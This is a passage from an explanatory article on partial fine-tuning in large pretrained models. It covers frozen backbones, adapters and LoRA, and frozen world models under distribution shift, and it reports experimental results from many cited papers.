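# Partial fine-tuning and parameter freezing in large pretrained models: effects on reuse and safety

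## What it means to train part of a model and keep the rest fixed

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on broad data such as web text, photographs or video. Partial fine-tuning trains it further for a particular use but changes only some of its parameters. The rest are frozen, meaning their values stay the same. Full fine-tuning lets every parameter change. Developers use partial fine-tuning for image classifiers, chat models, robots and software agents. They often freeze a component because they want to keep relying on it or reuse it in another domain. A frozen component can be "unchanged" in several senses, and whether developers can rely on it or reuse it depends on which of them hold.

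### Parameters, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate results are called the network's activations, its features or its representation of the input. Activations depend on both the parameters and the input, so two different photographs produce different activations even though the network's parameters stay the same.

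To train the network, a developer chooses a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Calculus then gives, for each parameter θᵢ, the slope ∂L/∂θᵢ, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Each training step moves the parameters against their slopes:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here η is the step size, and mᵢ is 1 if parameter i is trainable and 0 if it is frozen. In full fine-tuning, every mᵢ is 1.

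A frozen layer still takes part in training. Activations pass forward through it, and if there are trainable parameters earlier in the network, gradients must also pass back through it unless the developer inserts a stop-gradient, an operation that blocks them. Freezing a layer therefore avoids the work of updating it, but training may still require computing through it.

### Where developers draw the line

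The smallest intervention freezes the whole pretrained network, called the backbone, and trains a new head, a small output module that turns the backbone's features into an answer or an action. A head can be a single matrix or something slightly more complex. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) studies heads that use a small trained attention module to pool the features of a frozen backbone.

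A developer can also unfreeze some of the original layers, usually the last ones. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (2025) describes some early methods that unfreeze layers gradually during training. The trainable weights don't have to make up whole layers. *Task-Aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Pre-Trained Models at the Edge* (2025) describes selective fine-tuning as a binary mask over the existing weights, which amounts to setting the switch mᵢ above separately for each weight.

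Other methods leave every original weight unchanged and add new ones. Adapters are small networks inserted between or inside the layers. *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes soft prompts as learned vectors attached to the model's input or hidden states. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add the product of two small trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. With adapters and soft prompts, developers typically train less than 1% of all parameters, according to *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025).

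These options differ in what happens to the frozen part when the outside input is exactly the same as before:

| What the developer trains | What stays frozen | What the frozen layers receive for the same outside input |
|---|---|---|
| A new head | The whole backbone | The same activations as before |
| The last few layers | The earlier layers | The same activations as before |
| The first few layers | The later layers | Altered activations |
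| Inserted adapters or LoRA | All original weights | Altered activations, from the first addition onward |
| Soft prompts | All original weights | The old input plus extra learned vectors |
| A scattered subset of weights | The remaining weights | Altered activations after the first changed weight |

Adding a new head leaves the backbone's features unchanged, whereas adding an adapter in an early layer alters the features computed after it, even though neither changes the original weights. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a common claim in the literature when it describes added modules as allowing adaptation "while retaining the base model's knowledge". The original weights are retained, and a developer can recover the old model by removing the modules. With the modules in place, however, the network computes a different function, and testing is needed to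 determine whether it still answers the old questions correctly.

### Policies and world models

Robots and software agents act, and for them it helps to separate two functions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the history of an interaction to a probability distribution over actions. "World model" has many meanings, as Zhu complains, but the one needed here is a model that takes the history and an action and predicts the next observation. Write hₜ for everything observed and done up to time t, including the task, aₜ for the action and oₜ₊₁ for the observation that follows:

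policy: p(aₜ | hₜ)

world model: p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

For example, an agent might type commands into a terminal. Its history might be a request to tidy a folder, followed by a listing of the folder's contents. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible next commands. Given one of those commands, the world model assigns probabilities to what the terminal will print.

Both functions are conditional predictions, and multiplying them gives the joint probability of the action and its result:

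p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = p(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

One sequence model can therefore supply both a policy and a world model. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. If it trains on a transcript that alternates observations (a terminal's replies) and actions (commands), its predictions of the commands form part of the policy, and its predictions of the replies form part of the world model. Zhu shows that if each action instead comes after the observation it produces, the same training yields a forecast of the observation made without knowing the action, and an "inverse" model that infers the action from its result. Zhu also cautions that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate dynamics, particularly after unfamiliar actions or over long stretches.

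In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) run a language agent on its tasks and train it on the transcripts with two losses. The policy loss covers only action tokens and rewards actions that led to success. The world-modeling loss covers only observation tokens and rewards correct prediction. Each token's computation can draw only on earlier tokens, so an observation cannot influence the choice of the action before it. Both losses update the same parameters, so a developer cannot simply freeze the world model and train the policy.

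Other designs make it easier to freeze one part and train the rest. In a benchmark from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), a shared encoder feeds an action head, and separate heads combine the encoder's features with the chosen action to predict the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends. A developer could freeze the prediction heads, but if the shared encoder kept training, those heads would receive features they had never been fitted to. Freezing is easiest when the parts are separate networks. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) pairs a world model of 0.6 billion parameters with a policy of 8 or 32 billion, so a developer can freeze either one while training the other.

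A perfect world model would work equally well for every policy, because the terminal's reply to a command does not depend on how the agent chose the command. But learned world models are approximations, fitted to data that an earlier policy collected. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a developer can be certain of such a model's accuracy only on average over that data.

### Three meanings of "unchanged"

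A developer who calls a frozen component unchanged may mean that it computes the same function, that it still receives the same kind of input, or that the rest of the system uses its output as before. Freezing guarantees only the first, so the same input gives the same output. The other two depend on things outside the component.

The inputs to the frozen layers can change in two ways. Training may alter an earlier layer, so that even a familiar photograph produces unfamiliar inputs to the frozen layers. The data entering the system may also change, because the system has moved to a new domain or because a new policy leads it into new situations. A difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift.

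A change in how a frozen model is used is easier to overlook. In the system that Montgomery and Wang's team built, the world model predicts a tool's output while the tool is still running, so that the policy can start on its next action early. When the real output arrives, the pipeline compares the two and discards any work based on a wrong prediction, so an error wastes some computation. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a robot's policy on labels derived from outcomes imagined by a world model, so an error can cause a bad action to be labeled as good. If someone moved a frozen world model from the first role, where its predictions are checked, to the second, where they are not, each mistake would do more harm even though the error rate had not changed.

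### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up, to show how the same function can give worse results. A frozen world model predicts the next state wrongly in 2% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The old policy meets unfamiliar states 5% of the time, so the overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.034, or 3.4%.

The developer then fine-tunes the policy and leaves the world model alone. The new policy meets unfamiliar states half the time:

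0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.16, or 16%.

Suppose the system plans by predicting 20 steps ahead, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of an error-free prediction is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, under the old policy and 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, under the new one. The new policy changed only the mix of familiar and unfamiliar states, while the world model's parameters and its error rates within each kind of state are the same as before.

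The last step relies heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. If unfamiliar states instead come in blocks, so that each 20-step run lies wholly in familiar territory or wholly outside it, the error rates per step are still 3.4% and 16%, but the share of clean runs is about 63% under the old policy and 33% under the new one. That is still a large fall, but much smaller than the fall from 50% to 3%. The example also leaves out what happens after a mistake. A world model that predicts many steps ahead takes its own output as its next input, so a single early error can corrupt every later prediction.

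The weighted average has a general form. *Live in the Moment* (2022) writes the relevant error of a learned model as an expectation over the states and actions that the current policy visits:

expected error = E₍ₛ,ₐ₎∼ρ [ error(s, a) ]

where ρ is the distribution of visited states and actions. Freezing the world model fixes error(s, a). Training the policy changes ρ.

There is a reason to expect a shift in the bad direction, even if the jump from 5% to 50% may look contrived. A policy trained inside the world model is rewarded for any success the model predicts, even if that success would not happen in reality. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how this training can push a policy towards unusual states and actions where the model wrongly predicts high returns. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) treats the problem as inherent in control with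 a fixed, pretrained model, and counters it by penalising states where several learned models disagree.

### Measurements of the same effect

Measurements support this mechanism, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a predictive model on the states that one policy visited. They then kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. It rose more slowly when the original dataset was larger, so the added error on unfamiliar states depends partly on how well the developer's initial data covered the possible states.

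*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tests frozen world models on altered room layouts and maps where their errors increase, after subtracting each model's error on its own training layout. In one type of model, trained on near-optimal demonstrations, error rose only in the region whose geometry had changed, where the median error was 75 times that of the cells common to both layouts. More exploratory training data removed this sharp failure. Two other types of model showed a less clear pattern because other weaknesses dominated their errors.

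The result is much milder for the terminal agent. Montgomery and colleagues froze one copy of their world model after step 100 of training the 8-billion-parameter policy and kept updating another. They compared the two copies on the same policy's behaviour by counting how often the predicted output arrived in time and exactly matched the real one.

| Policy step | Policy's success rate | Frozen world model, exact matches | Updated world model, exact matches |
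|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.95% | 59.07% | 59.07% |
| 200 | 68.68% | 57.88% | 62.64% |
| 300 | 73.95% | 54.19% | 59.87% |
| 400 | 76.84% | 55.96% | 64.01% |
| 500 | 80.26% | 57.35% | 66.45% |

Of the final gap of 9.1 percentage points between the frozen and updated copies, only 1.7 points come from the frozen copy getting worse, over 400 steps in which the policy improved a great deal. The other 7.4 points are improvement that the frozen copy missed. Some of that improvement may come from the updated copy having received more training data, and not from the data being more recent; the comparison cannot separate the two. Even the frozen copy was useful, since at step 500 the agent took 41.98 seconds per task with no world model, 39.74 with the frozen one and 38.06 with the updated one.

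The gap is wider for robots. Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from 64 episodes of tabletop curling in two versions of a video world model, one frozen after its initial training and one that they had kept adapting to the robot's real experience. In the first quarter of each episode, the average error between the predicted images and the real recordings was 12.48 for the frozen version and 10.50 for the adapted one. By the last quarter, it was 23.73 for the frozen version and 14.47 for the adapted one. The adapted version had trained on those same episodes, so the comparison overstates its advantage, probably by a good deal. Still, the widening gap fits the point about predictions that build on earlier predictions. The terminal world model starts each prediction from the real history, while the curling model builds on its own earlier frames.

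Results on the physical robot were similar. In a task of tossing balls into a bucket, the policy's success rate started at 25.56%. It rose to 26.67% after training with the frozen world model, a gain of one successful throw in 90, and to 40.00% after training with the adapted one. Developers don't necessarily have to retrain the world model constantly, though. *WoVR* (2026) reports the same drift between a robot policy and its simulator, and refines the simulator only rarely, on a limited set of new trials.

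### Why developers freeze parameters anyway

Developers usually give four reasons for freezing, and each is a hypothesis that a particular model and dataset may or may not bear out.

The best-supported reason to train only part of a model is that it takes fewer resources. *A Survey on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2025) attributes large savings in storage, memory and computation to training only the added modules. These savings are mostly in training. *Task-Aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that adapters and soft prompts add work every time the finished model runs. A frozen component can also add overhead at run time, as with the terminal agent, which worked more slowly.

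Another reason to freeze parameters is scarce data. With a few hundred examples and billions of adjustable parameters, a network can memorise the examples and learn little that carries over to new ones. Training fewer parameters reduces this risk. Freezing fails if the frozen features lack something the new task needs, because training only the head cannot supply it.

Freezing is also supposed to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Frozen weights keep their values, but abilities depend on the whole network, and a small addition can change what every later layer receives, as the table of training options shows. For the same reason, freezing the parameters thought to produce refusal, the trained behaviour of declining harmful requests, may not preserve that behaviour.

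Finally, a company can reuse one backbone for many tasks by storing the large frozen part once and keeping a small head or adapter for each. This is cheap and convenient, but people are also tempted to reuse the backbone's old test results, which apply only to the inputs and uses originally tested. For a new domain, the developer needs to test the assembled system on the new data, ideally alongside a version whose backbone was also trained.

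## Image and language features kept fixed on unfamiliar data

A developer can check whether a frozen backbone is still reliable by attaching a new head, training only the head on one kind of data, and measuring accuracy on another kind. Researchers did much of the early work on image classifiers, but they also froze a language model and gave it images and proteins as input. The claim that frozen image features often handle unfamiliar pictures better than fine-tuned ones still holds under some conditions. The claim about language models was challenged within months, and only part of it still holds.

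### Frozen features on shifted images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways of adapting a pretrained image model. Head-only training, also called linear probing, fits a single linear layer on the frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialised head and updates the whole model at once. Head-first training fits the head on the frozen backbone, then trains the whole model. The backbones were ResNet-50 networks and, for the ImageNet tests, a vision transformer from CLIP, which was pretrained to match images to captions.

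They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. In DomainNet, the training images were sketches, and the shifted images were photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories. In Living-17, "bear" meant black bears and sloth bears during training, and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test. A classifier of satellite images trained on North America and then faced Africa and Europe. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, faced four variants of it. The average accuracies were:

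| What the developer trains | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training beats full fine-tuning by an average of 7 points on shifted data, but most of that gap comes from three test sets: DomainNet (79.7% against 55.5%), ImageNet-R (70.6% against 52.4%) and ImageNet-A (45.7% against 27.8%). On the other seven, head-only training leads by little more than 1 point on average. It does worse on the two sets that closely copy the training data, by almost 10 points on one of them, CIFAR-10.1. So full fine-tuning sometimes does much worse than head-only training on distant data, but often only slightly worse. DomainNet is also slightly unusual in that full fine-tuning did worse there even on familiar sketches, possibly because the training set was small.

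Simple overtraining doesn't explain the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, which a developer could not normally do, full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training. Head-first training was best or close to best on all ten shifted sets and used about the same amount of computation as full fine-tuning.

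### How training everything damages good features

A model with three parameters is enough to produce the effect. Let the prediction be

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features and v is the head. The true answer is x₁ + x₂. The features are already perfect, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the head starts at v = 0.5. The only training example is the point (1, 0), with target 1. The point (0, 1) stands for shifted data.

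Training the head alone moves v to 1. The prediction becomes x₁ + x₂, which is right everywhere, including at (0, 1).

Now train everything. The loss is L = ½(vb₁ − 1)², and r = vb₁ − 1 is the error on the training point. Under gradient flow, the limit of ordinary training as the step size shrinks to zero, the parameters move as follows:

dv/dt = −r·b₁

db₁/dt = −r·v

db₂/dt = 0

The last line is zero because x₂ is zero at the training point, so the data contain no information about b₂. Multiplying the first line by 2v and the second by 2b₁ shows that v² and b₁² both change at the rate −2r·v·b₁, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

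Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives

v⁴ + 0.75v² − 1 = 0

so v² ≈ 0.693, v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20. The training point is now exactly right, but the prediction at (0, 1) is vb₂ ≈ 0.83 instead of 1. The head stopped short of 1 because b₁ had grown to make up the rest. b₂ kept its value throughout, as a frozen parameter would, and the prediction that relies on it is still wrong, because the head now suits an altered b₁. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion: training moves the features in the directions that the training data cover and leaves the others where they were. Stopping early would not help here, since v rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.83 and the prediction at (0, 1) rises with it.

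Head-first training removes the problem because it brings the error to zero before the features can change. Once v = 1, r = 0 and all three rates of change are zero, so unfreezing the features has no effect. A nearly correct head works almost as well. Full training from v = 0.9 ends with a prediction of about 0.95 at (0, 1), compared with about 0.79 from v = 0.

### What the proof assumes about the features

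The general proof replaces b₁ and b₂ with a matrix of features and v with a vector. It assumes that some ideal set of features exists from which a linear head could give the right answer on both familiar and shifted data, and that the pretrained features lie within a distance ε of that ideal. It also assumes that the shifted data contain directions absent from the training data. Under these conditions, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error of full fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training. Leaving out the constants, it has the form

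√(shifted error) ≥ C(φ) − ε

where φ measures how poorly the starting head matches the ideal one, and C grows with φ. As ε shrinks to zero, the shifted error of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

The bound is informative only when the features are good, because a large ε makes its right-hand side negative. With poor features, full fine-tuning can be more accurate than head-only training. If b₂ = 1.5 in the small model, head-only training predicts 1.5 at (0, 1), while full fine-tuning predicts about 1.25, which is closer to the truth because a head that is too small partly cancels a feature that is too large. Kumar's team acknowledge that errors can cancel like this but think it unlikely in practice.

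Full fine-tuning also has an advantage when the features are wrong on the training data. Suppose b₂ = 0.5 and the training set contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with target 1. The best head is v = 1.2, which predicts 1.2 and 0.6, whereas full fine-tuning can fit both points exactly.

Image models behave in much the same way. With an older, weaker backbone, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 images and head-only training scored 66%. With the better backbone, head-only training did better, scoring 82.2% against 77.8% for full fine-tuning.

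The team prove much less about head-first training. Their proof covers only perfect features, where head-only training already makes no errors, so the evidence that head-first training beats head-only training on real images is experimental. They also found that full fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 images by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts this order, but in the linear model features in unseen directions do not move at all, whereas in the real network the features of shifted images moved almost as far as those of familiar ones. Head-first training moved both by about 0.001, which is more persuasive evidence that the starting head matters.

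### When the task needs a feature the backbone lacks

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends this account to language models. It approximates the change in the features of an input x, when training moves the parameters only slightly, as

Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here V₀ is the starting head, δᵢ is the error signal on training example i, and Θ measures how strongly training on xᵢ moves the features of x. In the three-parameter model, Θ between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, which is why b₂ did not change. Head-first training works by shrinking δᵢ. But if the backbone lacks something the task needs, no head can shrink δᵢ to zero, and the features will still move when the developer unfreezes them.

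Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse that case using a network that has learned every feature the task needs except one. A head trained on the frozen features adjusts its weights to compensate for the missing feature, and head-first training then fails to reach zero test error. Their alternative trains all layers but updates the head much faster than the features, which keeps the head close to its best fit. They also start the unused unit with very small weights, so it changes direction much faster than the others. In the mathematical limit, this method learns the missing feature while the old ones stay fixed, and the number of examples required does not depend on how many features the network already had. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and features at right angles to one another, so the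 method is not yet a practical recipe. On Living-17, however, Kumar's team had found that head-first training did better than a higher learning rate for the head.

A randomly initialized head can also cause problems in language models. Developers often build a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, by putting a new scoring head on a language model. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) attributes reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar data partly to feature distortion. Its method keeps the original text-generation head and trains on a weighted sum of the scoring loss and a text-generation loss, so that the shared features stay useful for generating text.

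### Stronger backbones

Kumar's team expected the advantage of frozen features to grow as pretraining improved. Frozen features have become strong. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a frozen 7-billion-parameter image model with linear heads was the most robust to image corruptions of the models compared. That is good evidence that a developer can reuse such a backbone widely, but it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have done worse.

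*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) comes closer to a test. It adapts DINOv3 to find manipulated regions in images, and compares full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on frozen weights. The adapters performed better at every backbone size. With plentiful training data from several sources, full fine-tuning scored only 2.1 points lower on F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms, but its performance collapsed when data was scarce.

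Results for models of brain recordings are more mixed. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), full fine-tuning performed worse than a frozen backbone with a trained head in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. A developer therefore can't assume that the better method for one backbone will be better for another. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, which is plausible, but it did not try head-first training, the obvious way to check.

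More pretraining data doesn't necessarily help a model stay accurate on unfamiliar images after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), two vision transformers started with similar accuracy on such images. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned images, lost more of that accuracy than the one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K. One remedy is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes this method as giving CLIP a good balance between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

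Developers who freeze the whole backbone must still choose which layer to attach the head to. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the final layers of vision transformers perform worse as the new data differ more from the pretraining data, and that intermediate layers decline less. A poor result from a head on the last layer may therefore mean that the useful features are in earlier layers.

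### Which layers to train for which shift

If a developer has a small labelled sample from the shifted domain, the best choice may be to freeze the later layers and train the early ones. This differs from the usual methods described in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), which unfreeze the network from the last layer backwards or give early layers smaller learning rates, because early layers are assumed to be general-purpose.

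The three-parameter model shows when that advice fails. Start from a perfect model, v = b₁ = b₂ = 1, and consider two changes. In one, a faulty sensor doubles x₁, so the single training point is (2, 0) with target 1. In the other, the sensor is fine but all the answers double, so the training point is (1, 0) with target 2. The predictions at the unseen point (0, 1) are then:

| What changes | Correct answer | Train the head | Train the features | Train both |
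|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input doubles | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All answers double | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Every option fits its training point perfectly. Only training the part that corresponds to the change also gets the unseen point right.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found this pattern in real image classifiers. They trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Training the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block when the categories stayed the same but contained new subtypes, and the last layer when the relation between features and labels changed. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, training the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 percentage points in accuracy.

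They also tested two naturally occurring shifts. On tissue images from different hospitals, which differ in lighting, training only the embedding layer, the first layer of the network, reached 95.6%, against 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite images from new regions, training the last three blocks reached 44.9%, against 38.9%. These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because they compare the best of several blocks with a single alternative. An automatic rule that chose layers by the size of their gradients also beat full fine-tuning but did not match the best manual choice. The advantage shrank as the amount of target data grew.

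Freezing mattered most when the model adapted itself without labels. Lee and colleagues updated a classifier on a stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures by training it to make more confident and consistent predictions. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 46.5%. When it updated every layer and kept the changes from one image to the next, accuracy fell to 1.8%. Updating only the first block gave 49.0%.

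Later work studies other models. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) trains only the scale and shift parameters in a network's normalisation layers, and argues that how well the training sample represents the new domain matters more than how far that domain is from the old one. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate physics simulations. On unfamiliar geometries, a frozen backbone with small added modules had an error of 0.0412, against 0.0387 for full fine-tuning, though the figures come from a single draw of the data. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) adapts robot models by choosing how much trainable capacity to give each region of the model.

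### A frozen language model on images, logic and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested a much larger jump between domains in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They took GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text, and froze its attention and feedforward layers, which contain almost all of its parameters, including all those that combine different parts of the input. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's position) and the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. When the inputs were small photographs, the trained parameters made up about 0.086% of the network.

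In the first of seven tasks, bit memory, the model recalls a string of bits from a partly masked copy. In bit XOR, it compares two strings bit by bit, and in ListOps, it computes the value of nested operations such as maximum and minimum. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 appears twice, once in patches and once as a sequence of single grey pixels, which is much harder. In the last task, the model assigns a protein to one of 1,195 structural classes. The table compares the frozen language model with the same design using frozen random weights, and with transformers trained fully from scratch.

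| Task | Frozen language model | Frozen random weights | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein class | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that language pretraining produces computation that is useful for many kinds of data, but their own controls complicate this a little. On ListOps, random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's reached 37.4%, so most of the gain there came from the scale of the weights. Scale cannot explain all the results, though, because these weights did worse than ordinary random weights on CIFAR-10.

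GPT-2's accuracy on images also depended heavily on the small part that was trained. With a random input layer and only the output layer trained, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25%. Also training the normalisation parameters raised it to 54%, then adding the input layer raised it to 60% and adding the position embeddings raised it to 68%. GPT-2 became a decent image classifier once training could change the inputs to its frozen layers.

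### The learning-rate objection

Four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) reran four of the tasks in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. The original experiments had used one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly everything. Rothermel's team tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for each method, chose the best on separate validation data and repeated each run three times. They also fixed a fault in the ListOps data that had cut off long expressions and dropped their closing brackets, making many impossible to solve.

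| What trains, and from which weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small parts only, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Small parts only, language weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Everything, random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Everything, language weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training beat freezing on all four tasks. The learning rate of 0.001 was just below the rate at which the fully trained networks collapsed, while the frozen ones tolerated it. This makes sense because the Adam optimiser moves each trainable parameter by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate, so the same rate changes a network far more when all 124 million parameters can move. Lu and colleagues had tried unfreezing all of GPT-2 without changing the learning rate, a choice they called suboptimal,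 and got 32.9% on CIFAR-10, whereas Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7%.

The objection refutes the claim that freezing matches full training, but not the narrower claim that language pretraining helps, since frozen language weights beat frozen random weights on every task. Language weights also helped the fully trained model on the pixel version of CIFAR-10, though not on the patch version or on ListOps. Rothermel's team did not rerun the protein task, where the comparison with full training relied on a published result for a different model.

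### Later tests of language weights on images

Recent work mostly supports the narrower claim that training on language can help with vision. In *Better Together* (2025), an ImageNet classifier that started from the weights of BERT, an older language model, outperformed one trained from scratch, whether or not the backbone was frozen. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models on images and text together. Visual understanding improved steadily as up to 200 billion tokens of text were added to a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data. However, nothing was frozen, and the models with more text also had more training overall, so the result bears on whether language helps vision but not on whether a developer can keep language weights frozen.

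*Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that transfer to a new kind of data requires mapping that data into the relevant regions of the pretrained model's feature space. This claim fits the large gains Lu's team got from training the input side of GPT-2.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3.2-1B. Starting from its language weights gave 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.7% from scratch, and 67.7% on ImageNet, compared with 64.0%. They also tried adding an intermediate stage that trains the language model on images with random labels, to accustom it to visual input. Freezing some of the language layers during this stage sometimes worked better than training them all. This is some evidence for partial freezing, which the 2021 experiments no longer provide.

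The size of the gain from language weights is harder to trust. Llama trained from scratch did worse on CIFAR-10 than the much smaller GPT-2, which reached 86.0%, so the baseline may have been weak. Luo and Shen trained from both starting points under identical conditions, which can favour one of them, as the dispute over the learning rate showed.

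## Low-rank adapters added to fixed weights

Developers who fine-tune a large language model with its original weights frozen usually use low-rank adapters (LoRA). Models adapted this way tend to forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, but they often learn less too, and a high learning rate can make them forget more.

### How an adapter changes a layer

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. The developer takes a pretrained weight matrix W₀, freezes it and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

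W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. Given an input x, A computes r weighted sums of the numbers in x, and B turns them into a correction to W₀x. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model's behavior is initially unchanged.

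A 4096 by 4096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the adapter's two matrices, A and B, contain 32,768 numbers each, so the developer trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices at rank 4. The adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

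The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates it by counting multiplications. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the layer's output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA avoids only the last N² and adds about 6Nr for the adapter. With N = 4096 and r = 8, it needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

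### Removing or merging the adapter

Freezing W₀ keeps the original layer recoverable, but the adapter can still change the layer's output while it is attached. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, W₀ passes them through unchanged, and the adapter adds half of the first number to the second. The input (1, 0) then produces (1, 0.5). Removing the adapter restores (1, 0), but until then the next layer and anything else that reads this layer's output, including any safety probe, receives (1, 0.5). The input (0, 1) still produces (0, 1) because the adapter's weighted sum of the two numbers is zero. In a real model, a rank-8 adapter leaves the output for an input unchanged only if all eight of its weighted sums are zero, which ordinary activations will rarely satisfy exactly.

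Developers can also merge the adapter by computing W once and storing it in place of W₀. The model then runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W₀, but rounding can make the recovery slightly inexact, so it's safer to keep a copy of the original. An unmerged adapter leaves the original weight file unchanged, but the model behaves the same as the merged one, apart from rounding.

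### Learning less and forgetting less

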